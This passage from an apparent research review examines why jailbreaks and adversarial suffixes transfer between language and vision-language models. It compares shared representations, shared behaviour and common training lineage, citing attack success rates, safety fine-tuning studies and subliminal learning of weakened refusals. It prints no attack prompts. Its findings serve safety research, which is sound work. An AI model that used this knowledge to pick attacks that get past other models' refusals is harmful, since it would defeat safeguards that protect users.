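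Transfer rates of 0% matter as much as rates of 100%, because they show that giving two models the same input makes transfer possible but does not guarantee it when the models compute different functions, as real models do. Suffixes also seemed to transfer better between VLMs built on the same language model, while a shared vision component made little difference. Some of the highest rates may therefore come from transfer between near copies of one language model.

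### When activation attacks do transfer

If mismatched coordinates stop these attacks from transferring, the attacks should transfer between models whose coordinates match. Gupta and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model a little further on three different datasets and saved copies along the way, which gave them 13 closely related versions. Continuous prompts transferred consistently between these versions, and many worked as well on the new version as on the source. For the same text, the activations of any two versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models.

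*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) found much the same with harmless prompts. It describes continuous prompts, which are vectors, that adapt a VLM to new image-recognition tasks. When moved to another version of the model, these vectors worked better than the model's own written description of them on 18 of 20 datasets. Most of their value still depended on the original model's geometry, but between closely related models, vectors can evidently preserve more of what made a prompt work than text does.

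Gupta and colleagues compared VLMs' activations on 100 test images. No two VLMs had similar activations just after the connector, but by the last layer, VLMs with the same language model had similar activations again. When the researchers attacked the vectors entering the language model, instead of the pixels, the attacks transferred. This fits the earlier finding that two VLMs with differently trained connectors did not share attacks.

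Neither experiment separates geometry from behaviour. Thirteen lightly modified copies of one model have nearly the same coordinates, but they also give nearly the same answers, so an attack that had overfitted to one copy would probably work on the rest. A stronger test would be to fit an alignment map between two independently trained models on ordinary text, then check whether an attack that fails when copied directly succeeds after the map translates it. Gupta and colleagues first described alignment as one property sufficient for transfer and acknowledged that there might be others. In the ICLR abstract, they say that aligning the spaces restores transfer and call alignment "the key mechanism". The experiments with near copies support the first description better than the second.

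### Are images really different from text?

The claim that images act like changes to activations is an analogy, and the theorem does not imply it. Two VLMs receive the same pixels, just as two language models receive the same words. If the VLMs computed the same function of pixels and text, every image attack would transfer between them, even if their connectors were very different. Schaeffer and colleagues found image attacks that failed to transfer, so the models must compute different functions, at least on the attack images.

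The connectors may well be where that difference arises. If so, a difference in input-output behaviour still blocks transfer, and we can describe it without putting images and text in separate categories. VLMs may behave alike on a narrower range of strange images than of strange texts. This reading also allows for the image attacks that do transfer, which would count against a strict rule that image attacks never transfer.

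### What a failed copy shows

Copying a continuous prompt directly from one model to another tests only whether the two models use the same coordinates. In the two-dimensional example, a quarter turn was enough to make the copy fail. The failure of continuous prompts to transfer therefore does not show that independently trained models represent language in fundamentally different ways.

Gupta and colleagues' measurements are consistent with a difference mainly in coordinates. Besides cosine similarity, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether the similarities between inputs in one model's activations match those in another's, and so ignores rotations. Some pairs of independent models had CKA scores of about 0.4, but others reached 0.99, even though their activations were nearly at right angles. The high scores should be read with some caution because the formula in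 the paper omits the centring step. Without that step, a large component present in all of a model's activations would push the score towards 1 whether or not the finer structure matched.

Researchers had met the same problem years earlier with harmless prompts. In *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) trained prompts to extract facts from a model, such as where Dante was born. Continuous prompts were the most accurate on the model they were trained on, but they failed on other models of the same width unless one model was a distilled version of the other. The researchers saw no reason why a prompt vector's absolute position in one model's space should mean anything in another's.

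Prompts made of ordinary tokens could be tried on any model, but they often lost accuracy too. Those trained on the smaller BERT model scored 50% on that model, 47% on the larger BERT and only 5% on the smallest GPT-2. However, the smallest GPT-2 reached only 11% even with prompts trained on GPT-2 itself. Prompts that generalised better contained more real English words. Sharing an input format is not enough for transfer, which agrees with the zero results among the text attacks on VLMs.

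Translating the vectors first can help. Su, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, trained a small network to convert continuous prompts for one model, RoBERTa, into prompts for a larger one, T5. They trained it only on judging whether laptop reviews were positive or negative. With a converted prompt for film reviews, T5 scored 83%, compared with 50% with a random prompt and 97% with one trained on T5 directly. On a different type of task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, T5 scored 32% with the converted prompt, the same as with a random one.

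This looks like partial evidence of a common geometry, but there is a simpler possible explanation. Su and colleagues trained the successful projector to raise T5's score on reviews, so it may have learned to output a prompt that makes T5 classify sentiment, almost regardless of its input. Feeding the projector random vectors would help test this. *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer* (2023) describes a method less open to this objection, because it involves no training on the task in the target model. The method transfers prompts between models through a "relative space", which describes each vector by its relation to shared reference points.

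### What a transferred jailbreak shows

The derivation holds for every invertible Q, including the identity. The same text attack can therefore succeed on two models whether their internals are identical or very different, and even a transfer rate of 100% would not show which is the case. Arguing for shared representations requires measuring the activations separately, as Angell and colleagues did.

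The internals of two models that behave identically can differ by more than a rotation. Suppose a model gives three prompts the activations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), so that the second prompt is the nearest neighbour of the first. If a second model divides the second coordinate of each activation by four and its readout multiplies it by four, the function is unchanged. But the third prompt is now at (0, 0.5), which makes it the nearest neighbour of the first. Such models can therefore have a low mutual nearest-neighbour overlap.

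Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, showed that this freedom is nearly unlimited in two-layer linear networks. They built one that solved its task perfectly while its hidden activations, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant. Networks with the same representations can also compute different functions. But the freedom shrinks under conditions that training may well favour. Networks that solve a task with the smallest possible weights all have the same pattern of similarities between inputs, and their representations differ only by rotations and reflections. Networks that tolerate small random changes to their weights must also use representations that reflect the task, whereas tolerating noise in the input imposes no such limit. If large language models are under similar pressures, their representations may be more alike than their shared behaviour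 requires.

Identical behaviour can also imply similar representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies models that, like language models, score each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final activation with a vector for that token. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities after every possible text, and the token vectors of one model span all the dimensions of its space, then the two models' final activations differ only by an invertible linear map, which amounts to a change of coordinates.

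Near agreement between two models' output probabilities reveals much less about whether their representations match. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models' probabilities can be arbitrarily close, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, even when no linear map relates their final activations. They found a similar mismatch between real image classifiers that performed about equally well. In their experiments on artificial data, wider networks tended to have more similar representations. Attack transfer is much weaker evidence than the probabilities in these theorems, because it shows only whether each model complied with each prompt.

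*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, but not the reverse. The guarantee covers tasks that could be solved from the activations. It is compatible with Braun and colleagues' finding that similar representations can have different functions, because that finding concerns what each network's own readout does with the activations.

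The behavioural account also has a gap: it doesn't explain why models from different companies should make the same mistakes on inputs that few people would ever write. If two models agree on every input, attacks will transfer between them, but this assumes that they already agree on jailbreaks. Agreement on ordinary requests doesn't justify that assumption. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) warns that models can have similar outputs on easy inputs and diverge on unusual ones, and jailbreaks are often very unusual. Two chatbots might refuse the same thousand plainly worded harmful requests and still differ on a thousand disguised ones.

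## The view that transfer comes from common training data and lineage

Chatbots from different companies may make the same odd mistakes because they learned from the same material. Their developers use much of the same public web text, reuse the same open safety datasets and sometimes train one model on another's answers. Some developers even start with the same model and fine-tune it in different ways.

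This view is compatible with both shared representations and shared behaviour, since common data could produce either. Its proponents dispute a common inference from transfer, which is that if separately developed models share a weakness, learning must converge on it and any capable model would have it. If two models inherited the weakness from the same source, the fact that they share it is no evidence for either claim.

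### Fragile patterns in image datasets

The idea comes from research on image classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that datasets contain patterns that predict the right label but can be reversed by a tiny change to the image. They call a pattern useful if it correlates with the label on average, and robust if it still does after the worst change an attacker is allowed to make.

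Suppose ear shape measures +1 on dogs and −1 on cats, while a faint texture measures +0.05 on dogs and −0.05 on cats. Both patterns predict the label perfectly, so nothing in ordinary training favors ear shape. But if an attacker can lower each measurement by 0.1, a dog's ear shape only falls to 0.9, while its texture falls to −0.05, the value for a cat. Two classifiers that both learned the texture would both mistake the dog for a cat.

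To show that such patterns exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They altered each picture imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier put it in a chosen wrong class, then labelled it as that class. In one version, every picture of a given class got the same new label, so all the dogs might be labelled as frogs. They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with the correct labels.

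The new classifier got 43.7% of the test pictures right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. A classifier that relied on how dogs visibly look would have labelled the test dogs as frogs and scored close to zero. The classifier's accuracy must therefore come from patterns that people cannot see but that also occur in ordinary photographs. When the researchers chose the wrong labels at random, accuracy was 63.3%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, accuracy was 64.4% with fixed labels and 87.9% with random ones.

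To connect these patterns to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained classifiers of five designs on the fixed-label pictures, which they had altered to fool a network called ResNet-50. Attacks on ResNet-50 transferred most often to the designs that learned most from those pictures. Five designs are a small sample, but the result is what we would expect if attacks transfer because two networks rely on the same fragile patterns.

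In one of several published replies, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the alterations had also added faint but robust patterns to the pictures. Using only robust patterns, a simple linear classifier trained on the random-label pictures scored 23.5% on the real test set, so these patterns can explain part of that result. The same method scored 6.8% when trained on the fixed-label pictures, which is worse than guessing. The fixed-label result is therefore stronger evidence, although its accuracy is lower.

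Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some attacks do not use shared patterns. He altered pictures so that they fooled one classifier but not ten others of the same design. These attacks worked 98.6% of the time on their target but only 0.8% of the time on a newly trained classifier, which standard attacks fooled 52.1% of the time. The low transfer is not very surprising, since he had selected against it. The more informative result is that a new classifier learned nothing useful about real pictures when he repeated the relabelling experiment with these altered ones. It scored 2.5% on the real test set, compared with 23.7% when he used standard attacks.

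In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team accepted that both kinds of attack exist and pointed out that Nakkiran's result fitted their trend line. They also denied having claimed that vulnerability comes purely from the dataset, noting that some model designs may be unable to learn a pattern in the data.

The training task also matters. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on pictures that contained only the fragile patterns. Networks trained with labels reached about 65% of the accuracy they would have had with ordinary pictures from the same collection. Networks trained without labels, by matching different views of the same picture, reached about 7%. Attacks also transferred poorly between networks trained in such different ways. Common data may therefore produce common weaknesses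 only when the training task is also similar. Language models meet that condition better than image models do, because nearly all of them learn by predicting the next token.

### What "independently trained" can mean

The image results do not clearly favour inheritance over convergence. Ilyas and colleagues expected two networks to learn the same fragile patterns even from separate samples of the same distribution. The networks would then be converging on patterns found in photographs in general, or at least in photographs collected and labelled in the same way, rather than inheriting them from a particular dataset.

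"Independently trained" is ambiguous. In image research it often means that two networks started from different random weights, even if they were trained on the same pictures. With chatbots it usually means that different companies made them, regardless of how much training text the models share. Two models with different starting weights, engineers and documents could still have learned to refuse from the same older chatbot's answers.

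Even large samples of models contain much shared ancestry. The 20 models that Angell and colleagues compared come from only three families, so 57 of the 190 pairs are from the same family. Shared ancestry may be why imitation within a family barely changed similarity. It could also explain part of the correlation between similarity and transfer in the whole sample, not only among the larger models. Computing the correlation from only the 133 cross-family pairs would remove the most obvious form of shared lineage, but not the effect of training on the same web text.

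### What models pass on when they imitate each other

*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024), an early study of optimised suffixes, gives mixed evidence about lineage. Meade, Patel and Reddy made suffixes using Vicuna and Guanaco, two sets of chat models fine-tuned from Meta's Llama models. They tried the suffixes on 13 open models and measured how much each suffix raised the attack success rate, with the classifier Llama Guard as the judge.

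Suffixes made on Vicuna alone transferred to the smaller Guanaco model, as we would expect from their common lineage. But some also transferred to MPT-7B-Chat, which comes from a different base model. On the 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma and Llama 2, the average increase in attack success was zero. These two had preference training, whereas the most vulnerable models had mostly learned to refuse by imitating examples.

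Meade and colleagues also reproduced an earlier finding that such suffixes transfer to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations between people and ChatGPT, so it might share a weakness with GPT-3.5 because it learned to imitate ChatGPT. This explanation is hard to confirm because OpenAI may have patched GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 against these attacks, and outsiders do not know what filters it uses with them.

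In the study's most useful experiment for this question, the researchers tested imitation directly by training the base model behind Llama 2 Chat on Llama 2 Chat's answers. Without any attack, this student model was almost as safe as the original. It gave harmful answers to 0.2% of requests on average across five benchmarks, compared with 0% for the original. Yet suffixes made for the student were quick to produce and often worked, while those made for the original were slow to produce and mostly failed.

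The student was built from the same base model as Llama 2 Chat and trained on its answers. It learned to refuse but not to resist attacks as robustly, so it had a weakness that Llama 2 Chat largely lacked. This counts against the simple idea that a model inherits its teacher's weaknesses. But it suggests that if many developers teach refusal by imitation, their models may all have the same shallow safeguards, whichever teacher they imitate.

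These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the researchers tested one type of attack, with three suffixes for each set of source models. They claimed only that transferable suffixes were hard to find reliably. Ball and colleagues later made 10,000 suffixes for each of four models and found that some transferred between a Llama model and a Qwen model. The suffixes varied greatly in strength, and some requests were much easier to jailbreak than others. With so much variation, a sample of three could easily miss the suffixes that transfer.

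### The same safety data on different base models

If common safety data caused common weaknesses, giving the same data to different base models should make them fail in similar ways. A study from September 2026 comes close to testing this. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B to refuse harmful requests, using three methods on each:

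- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers;
- reasoning-augmented fine-tuning, in which each example first explains whether the request is safe;
- ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), in which the model learns to favour a good answer over a bad one.

The two fine-tuning methods used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 from a public safety dataset called BeaverTails.

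The resulting models were vulnerable to different attacks. After supervised fine-tuning, role-play attacks succeeded 65% of the time on Llama, and Gemma was similarly vulnerable to attacks that reframe the request. Qwen was most vulnerable to encoded requests. Two types of encoding had each succeeded more than 70% of the time before the new training. One of them still worked 18.3% of the time after ORPO, while nearly every attack on Llama and every attack on Gemma failed.

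Qwen's weakness to encodings therefore came from its earlier history rather than from the safety data that all three models shared. Part of the difference may again just reflect how well each model can decode the request. The models also differed in how often they refused before the new training. Qwen refused 17.2% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, compared with 6.0% for Llama and 0.4% for Gemma, so it had evidently already learned some refusals, either from web text or from earlier post-training.

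The study also found that, within each base model, the three methods moved the refusal direction away from the original and from one another. The directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were always closer to each other than to the direction from reasoning-augmented training. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between the supervised fine-tuning and ORPO directions fell from 0.8 to 0.72 through the late layers. In the middle layers, all three of Gemma's directions moved closer together again, but in Qwen only those from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO did, and in Llama the effect was weakest.

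Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the training method, as well as the data, shapes how a model represents refusal. That is plausible, but the experiment does not fully separate the effect of the method from that of the data. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so it used a different set of 11,179 prompts, and the reasoning-augmented examples contained explanations written by GPT-4o that the other methods did not use. The directions were mostly stable when the researchers resampled the prompts used to compute them, with similarities above 0.9 except in some of Qwen's layers. But the researchers do not report repeating the training with a different random seed, so it is unclear how much the directions would differ between two runs of the same method.

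If the conclusion holds, two companies' models could represent refusal alike because their developers used similar training methods, even if the models had no training documents in common. The study does not establish whether this happens across companies, because it compared directions only within each base model, where the coordinates roughly match.

### Subliminal learning

Models can pass on traits through text unrelated to those traits, as when the students in the experiment by Konig and colleagues picked up weakened refusals from harmless answers. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up: researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, then have it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on these sequences sometimes comes to prefer cats too, although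 the sequences contain no reference to cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, models of the GPT-4.1 class and a Qwen model.

Their explanation relies on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Call those weights θ, and suppose that the teacher has since moved a small distance Δ, to θ + Δ. Let J describe how much the output for some input changes when each weight changes. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. One training step that shrinks the squared difference changes the student's weights by

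s = η JᵀJΔ

where η is a small positive step size. The dot product of this step with Δ is

s · Δ = η ‖JΔ‖²

This can never be negative, so whatever the input is about, the step moves the student in the teacher's direction or, at worst, at right angles to it.

For example, a model might have two weights, the second of which also controls how much it likes cats. If Δ = (1, 2), J = (1, 1) and η = 0.1, the outputs differ by 3, so the step is 0.1 × 3 × (1, 1) = (0.3, 0.3). This raises the second weight and makes the model like cats more, although the training was only about numbers. A student from a different starting point might have J = (1, −1). If the outputs again differ by 3, the step is (0.3, −0.3), and the student comes to like cats less. Without a common starting point, learning the numbers is therefore not guaranteed to transfer the trait.

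In most experiments, the effect is weak or absent between different base models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of a preference for cats, dogs or tigers between an OLMo model and a Qwen model in either direction. For instance, Qwen chose cats 2.0% of the time before training on numbers generated by OLMo and 1.2% after.

But a common starting point is not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small models whose developers had varied the starting weights, the training text or its order. They trained many students with different settings and measured the share that ended up with a stronger preference for the target animal than any control student. The table gives that share and, among those students only, the median gain in the probability of naming the animal.

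| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: everything | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: starting weights, but not corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
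| OLMo: corpus, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |

Some transfer remained after every change, including a switch between the Pythia and OLMo designs, but it was much weaker than between copies of one model. The medians overstate transfer in the weaker cases because they exclude students that did not beat the controls.

It is unclear whether subliminal learning explains why imitation made attacks transfer better in the experiment by Angell and colleagues. All three of their pairs combined models from different families, and subliminal learning is weakest between families. But their students learned from answers to a wide range of ordinary instructions, not from numbers. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), traits can pass between different models when the prompts cover a broad range of topics.

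*Beyond Owls* (2026) also used Alpaca, the same public collection of instructions, but its results suggest the opposite. A teacher model was trained to count letters, and student models were then trained on its answers to unrelated instructions. A student with the same base model as the teacher got better at counting letters. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control, although it could reach 80.9% when trained on the task directly. Counting letters is a skill and refusing is more like a disposition, so the two may not transfer in the same way.

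Subliminal learning in its original form is therefore an unlikely explanation for the cross-family results, and ordinary imitation is a simpler one. A cautious teacher may add warnings or decline borderline requests even in answers to harmless instructions, and a student from any family could learn that caution from the text itself. Researchers could check this by repeating Konig and colleagues' experiment with a teacher and students from different families. If weakened refusals still passed to the students, the researchers could filter out any visible warnings and see whether the effect remained.

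### How to separate inheritance from convergence

The decisive test would compare pairs of models, trained from different starting weights, that share their pre-training text, their safety examples, both or neither. For the pairs that share neither, separate teams would write each model's safety examples. Researchers would then take the attacks that succeed on one model in a pair and measure how much more often they succeed on the other than attacks of the same type usually do.

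If this excess stayed high in pairs of models that shared neither training text nor safety examples, convergence would be the better explanation. If it disappeared, the weakness would be inherited, and pairs that shared only one of the two would show which one it came from. All the models would need the same size and training method, since a common method could also produce common weaknesses.

Meade and colleagues, Angell and colleagues, and Nguyen and colleagues did not run this test. They all started from released models whose pre-training data they did not control. Tang and colleagues come closest, because they varied the starting weights and the corpus separately, but they studied preferences for animals, and their different corpora may still overlap. In an older precedent, Szegedy and colleagues split a set of handwritten digits in two so that the halves shared no images. Both halves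 still came from the same collection, so the experiment could not rule out that transfer came from patterns common to the whole collection.

Web text would pose the same difficulty. Two sets of documents can share no pages and still contain answers, including refusals, from the same few chatbots. Researchers could reduce this problem by using only text from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and having people write all the safety examples.

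## How similar the internal representations of different language models are

If attacks transfer because models share internal representations, separately trained models should also represent ordinary inputs similarly. Researchers have measured this on text and pictures and reached different answers, partly because "similar" can mean that two models group the same inputs together or, more strictly, that they agree on how far apart the inputs are.

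### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on the same statistical model of reality, even when they differ in training data and objectives. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real things. Pictures and text are like shadows of the same world, so a model that predicts either well enough would have to learn something about that world.

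Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect models' representations to converge. Each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer will work for models that can do many things. Larger models can get closer to the best possible solution, and if there is only one, they will also get closer to each other. Finally, training favours simple solutions, which makes a large model less likely to do the same task in an unusual way. Braun and colleagues showed with small linear networks that, without some such pressure, a model could solve its task with almost any internal arrangement.

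They also prove convergence for an idealised world. Suppose a model learns to distinguish pairs of things that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. The best it can do is to give each pair a similarity equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

If dogs and leads each appear in 10% of scenes, they would appear together in 1% by chance. If they appear together in 4%, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 4, or about 1.39. A model trained on photographs and a model trained on captions would arrive at the same number if every event had exactly one photograph and one caption, and neither left anything out. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real captions leave out a great deal.

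The argument is about how models represent the world, but a chatbot's refusals also depend partly on what its developer wants it to refuse. Models could develop similar representations of what a weapon is, and perhaps of which requests are dangerous, and still differ in how they turn that information into a refusal.

Huh and colleagues looked for convergence in real models using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They gave the captions to language models and the pictures to vision models, listed each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model, and scored how much the lists overlapped, keeping the score from the best-matching pair of layers. Better language models had more overlap with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16. This version of the overlap score divides by the number of neighbours rather than by the size of the union, so 0.16 means that two models shared 1.6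 neighbours out of ten on average. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

### Correcting the scores for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) attributes part of the apparent convergence to the models' size. Some similarity measures, including CKA, rise with the width of the models (the number of coordinates in each activation) even if the models have nothing in common. For n inputs and d coordinates, the CKA score of two unrelated models grows roughly as d/n, and in these comparisons d/n was as high as 8. The best score between any two layers will also be higher for deeper models by chance, because there are more pairs of layers to compare. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 80-layer models have 6,400.

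Nearest-neighbour overlap is much less vulnerable to the first problem. Its chance level is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours, whatever the width.

To correct any measure, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairing of inputs, so that a caption about a lighthouse might go with a picture of a horse, and compute the score again. Many shuffles show what scores unrelated representations would get. If the original study reported the best of many layer pairs, each shuffled version goes through the same search. Let τ be the score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

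s(corrected) = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

Suppose a pair of small models scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and a pair of large ones scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.36. Both corrected scores are about 0.22, so the apparent gain from size came from the higher threshold.

The researchers applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models. CKA scores correlated at 0.86 with the language models' ranking by ability before the correction and at 0.45 after it. For a measure based on Procrustes rotations, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For nearest-neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched the vision models more closely on which items were neighbours, but not on the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on local neighbourhoods rather than on one global geometry.

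A correlation of 0.45 is weaker but still positive. However, the 204 pairs involve only 12 language models, too few to distinguish 0.45 from zero with any confidence.

### Neighbours, distances and scale

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that comparing neighbour overlap with CKA changes two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, they joined all the items in each model into a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that connects every point, and counted the links that two models' trees shared. After correction, agreement on links also increased with the models' ability, which suggests that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

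The models agreed much less on distances at both scales. The researchers gave less credit for a shared link or neighbour if its distance differed between the models. When a 10% difference reduced the credit by about 9%, 83% to 86% of the score remained. When the same difference reduced the credit by about 61%, only 35% to 39% remained.

However, much of the spanning tree reflects local structure. The link between a point and its nearest neighbour always belongs to the tree, so at least half of the tree's links join nearest neighbours. This may be why the tree measure and the neighbour measure had a correlation of 0.97 across model pairs. The results are stronger evidence that models converge on which items are related than that they converge on the overall layout.

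Even agreement about neighbours may be coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, pointed out that with only 1,024 items, two models may place one car next to another because nothing closer is available. Among millions of items, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, and the language model's a car of the same make. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, agreement between one vision model and one language model on an item's ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement stayed stable when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection. They also found that agreement with vision models levelled off among recent language models that did well on reasoning tests.

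Pairs of models that process the same kind of data still had similarity scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. This matters more for attack transfer than the collapse in scores between image and text models, because text jailbreaks transfer between models that take text as input. But for language models, Koepke and colleagues give the example of two sizes of OpenLLaMA, which are closely related.

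### Comparisons between language models

The broadest evidence on models from different developers comes from Wolfram and Schein (2025), *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*. They ran 24 open models from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute on 2,048 web texts. In every layer of every model, they identified each text's ten nearest neighbours, the texts with the most similar activations. In every pair of models, layers at similar relative depths had more of these neighbours in common than other layers did.

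For one text about a climbing series, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B shared seven of the text's ten nearest neighbours. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six of ten, even though Llama's ten neighbours at layer 30 were all different from those at layer 10. The two models therefore seem to start with the same obvious grouping of texts and then rearrange them in similar ways across later layers.

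The similarities between models can still be superficial. Many of the neighbouring texts in the earlier layers ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. For random strings of characters, the early and late layers of different models agreed because they grouped the strings by their last few characters, while the middle layers did not agree. This result fits Angell and colleagues' explanation that cipher attacks transfer poorly because models share fewer ways of handling strange strings. Cipher text is not random, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

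Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, measured how well models agree on the distances between texts. For each of 16 models, from older text encoders to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, they ranked the distances between all pairs of texts, then correlated the rankings across models. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of web texts, but about 0.10 when each text was paired only with the nearest 0.5% of the collection.

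This is compatible with Gröger and colleagues' finding, though it looks like the reverse. Gröger and colleagues tested whether agreement between language and vision models grows with ability, whereas Wu and Khosla tested whether two language models agree more about distant texts or close ones. A pair of models can agree more about distant texts even if only its agreement about close texts improves with ability.

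The figure of 0.10 also understates local agreement, because the researchers counted a pair as close if it was close in either model. If two models were completely unrelated, almost every chosen pair would be close in one and at a random distance in the other, so a short distance in one would tend to go with a longer one in the other. When close pairs are a tiny fraction of the total, the expected correlation for unrelated models is about −0.6, well below 0.10. Wu and Khosla saw the same pattern with gradual weights that avoid this bias, so the drop in correlation among close pairs is probably real. But any correlation tends to shrink when it covers only a narrow range of distances.

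Koepke and colleagues found much higher agreement in a narrower test. They gave descriptions of photographs to six language models from different families and compared the distances between descriptions within each category of object. The correlations were 0.94 to 0.98. Fine-grained agreement between language models evidently depends on the models, the texts and the measure.

Wu and Khosla also tested how much of the agreement depends on meaning. They compared how one model arranges the original sentences with the distances in a second model between those sentences and altered versions. Reversing who did what, so that the doctor advised the president rather than the reverse, hardly changed the agreement, which suggests that it depended mostly on which words the sentences contained. Adding or removing a negation reduced the agreement from 0.43 to 0.18. Whether a request is harmful often depends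 on who does what to whom, so two models that organise topics alike may still represent harm differently.

### Maps from one model to another

Mapping one model's representations onto another's is a more practical test of how similar the two models are than computing a similarity score. If a steering vector still works after it is mapped into the other model, the two must have something usable in common.

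Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, compared the vectors that models use for individual tokens. A model uses input vectors to read tokens and output vectors, which are sometimes identical to the input vectors, to score possible next tokens. The researchers computed the similarity between every two of 20,000 tokens in each model, then compared the results across sizes within the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. GPT-2 models of different sizes arranged their tokens similarly, as did Llama 3 models in their output vectors. Gemma 2 models agreed less. The larger Llama 3 models have separate input and output vectors, and their input vectors were not arranged like those of the smaller models.

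Lee and colleagues used 100,000 tokens to fit a linear map A from one model's output vectors to another's. To transfer a steering vector v, they added a multiple of Av to the target model's activations. Vectors from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models usually affected the 8-billion-parameter model much as its own vectors did. In most cases, transferred vectors also reduced toxic text in GPT-2 models about as well as the models' own vectors. One of the behaviours steered in Llama 3 was labelled "refusal", but the sample question asks whether there is a God, so the result may not extend to harmful requests.

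Because the map came entirely from the vocabulary, its success may show only that the two models arrange output words similarly, not that they share a mechanism for making decisions. A steering vector that points towards the output vectors of certain tokens can make those tokens more likely without involving much of the model's other processing. For instance, the reverse of a vector for preferring immediate rewards pointed towards words such as "wait" and "delay".

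Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, fitted maps to the activations themselves. Their hypothesis is that if two models share a tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) and training data, some layer of one is related to some layer of the other by

h(target) ≈ A h(source) + b

where A is a matrix and b a constant shift. They argue that both models draw on the same large set of features and compress it into different numbers of dimensions. The shift cancels when the map carries a steering vector, because

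[A(h + v) + b] − [Ah + b] = Av

So Av should have the same effect in the target model as v had in the source model. In experiments within model families, steering vectors from small models could steer larger ones. For example, a vector from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters made a Gemma model with 9 billion write about dogs.

These two studies show that steering vectors can transfer between models of different sizes in the same family, which share a vocabulary and probably much of their training data. Neither study shows that the vectors transfer between models from different companies, where the transfer of attacks is harder to explain.

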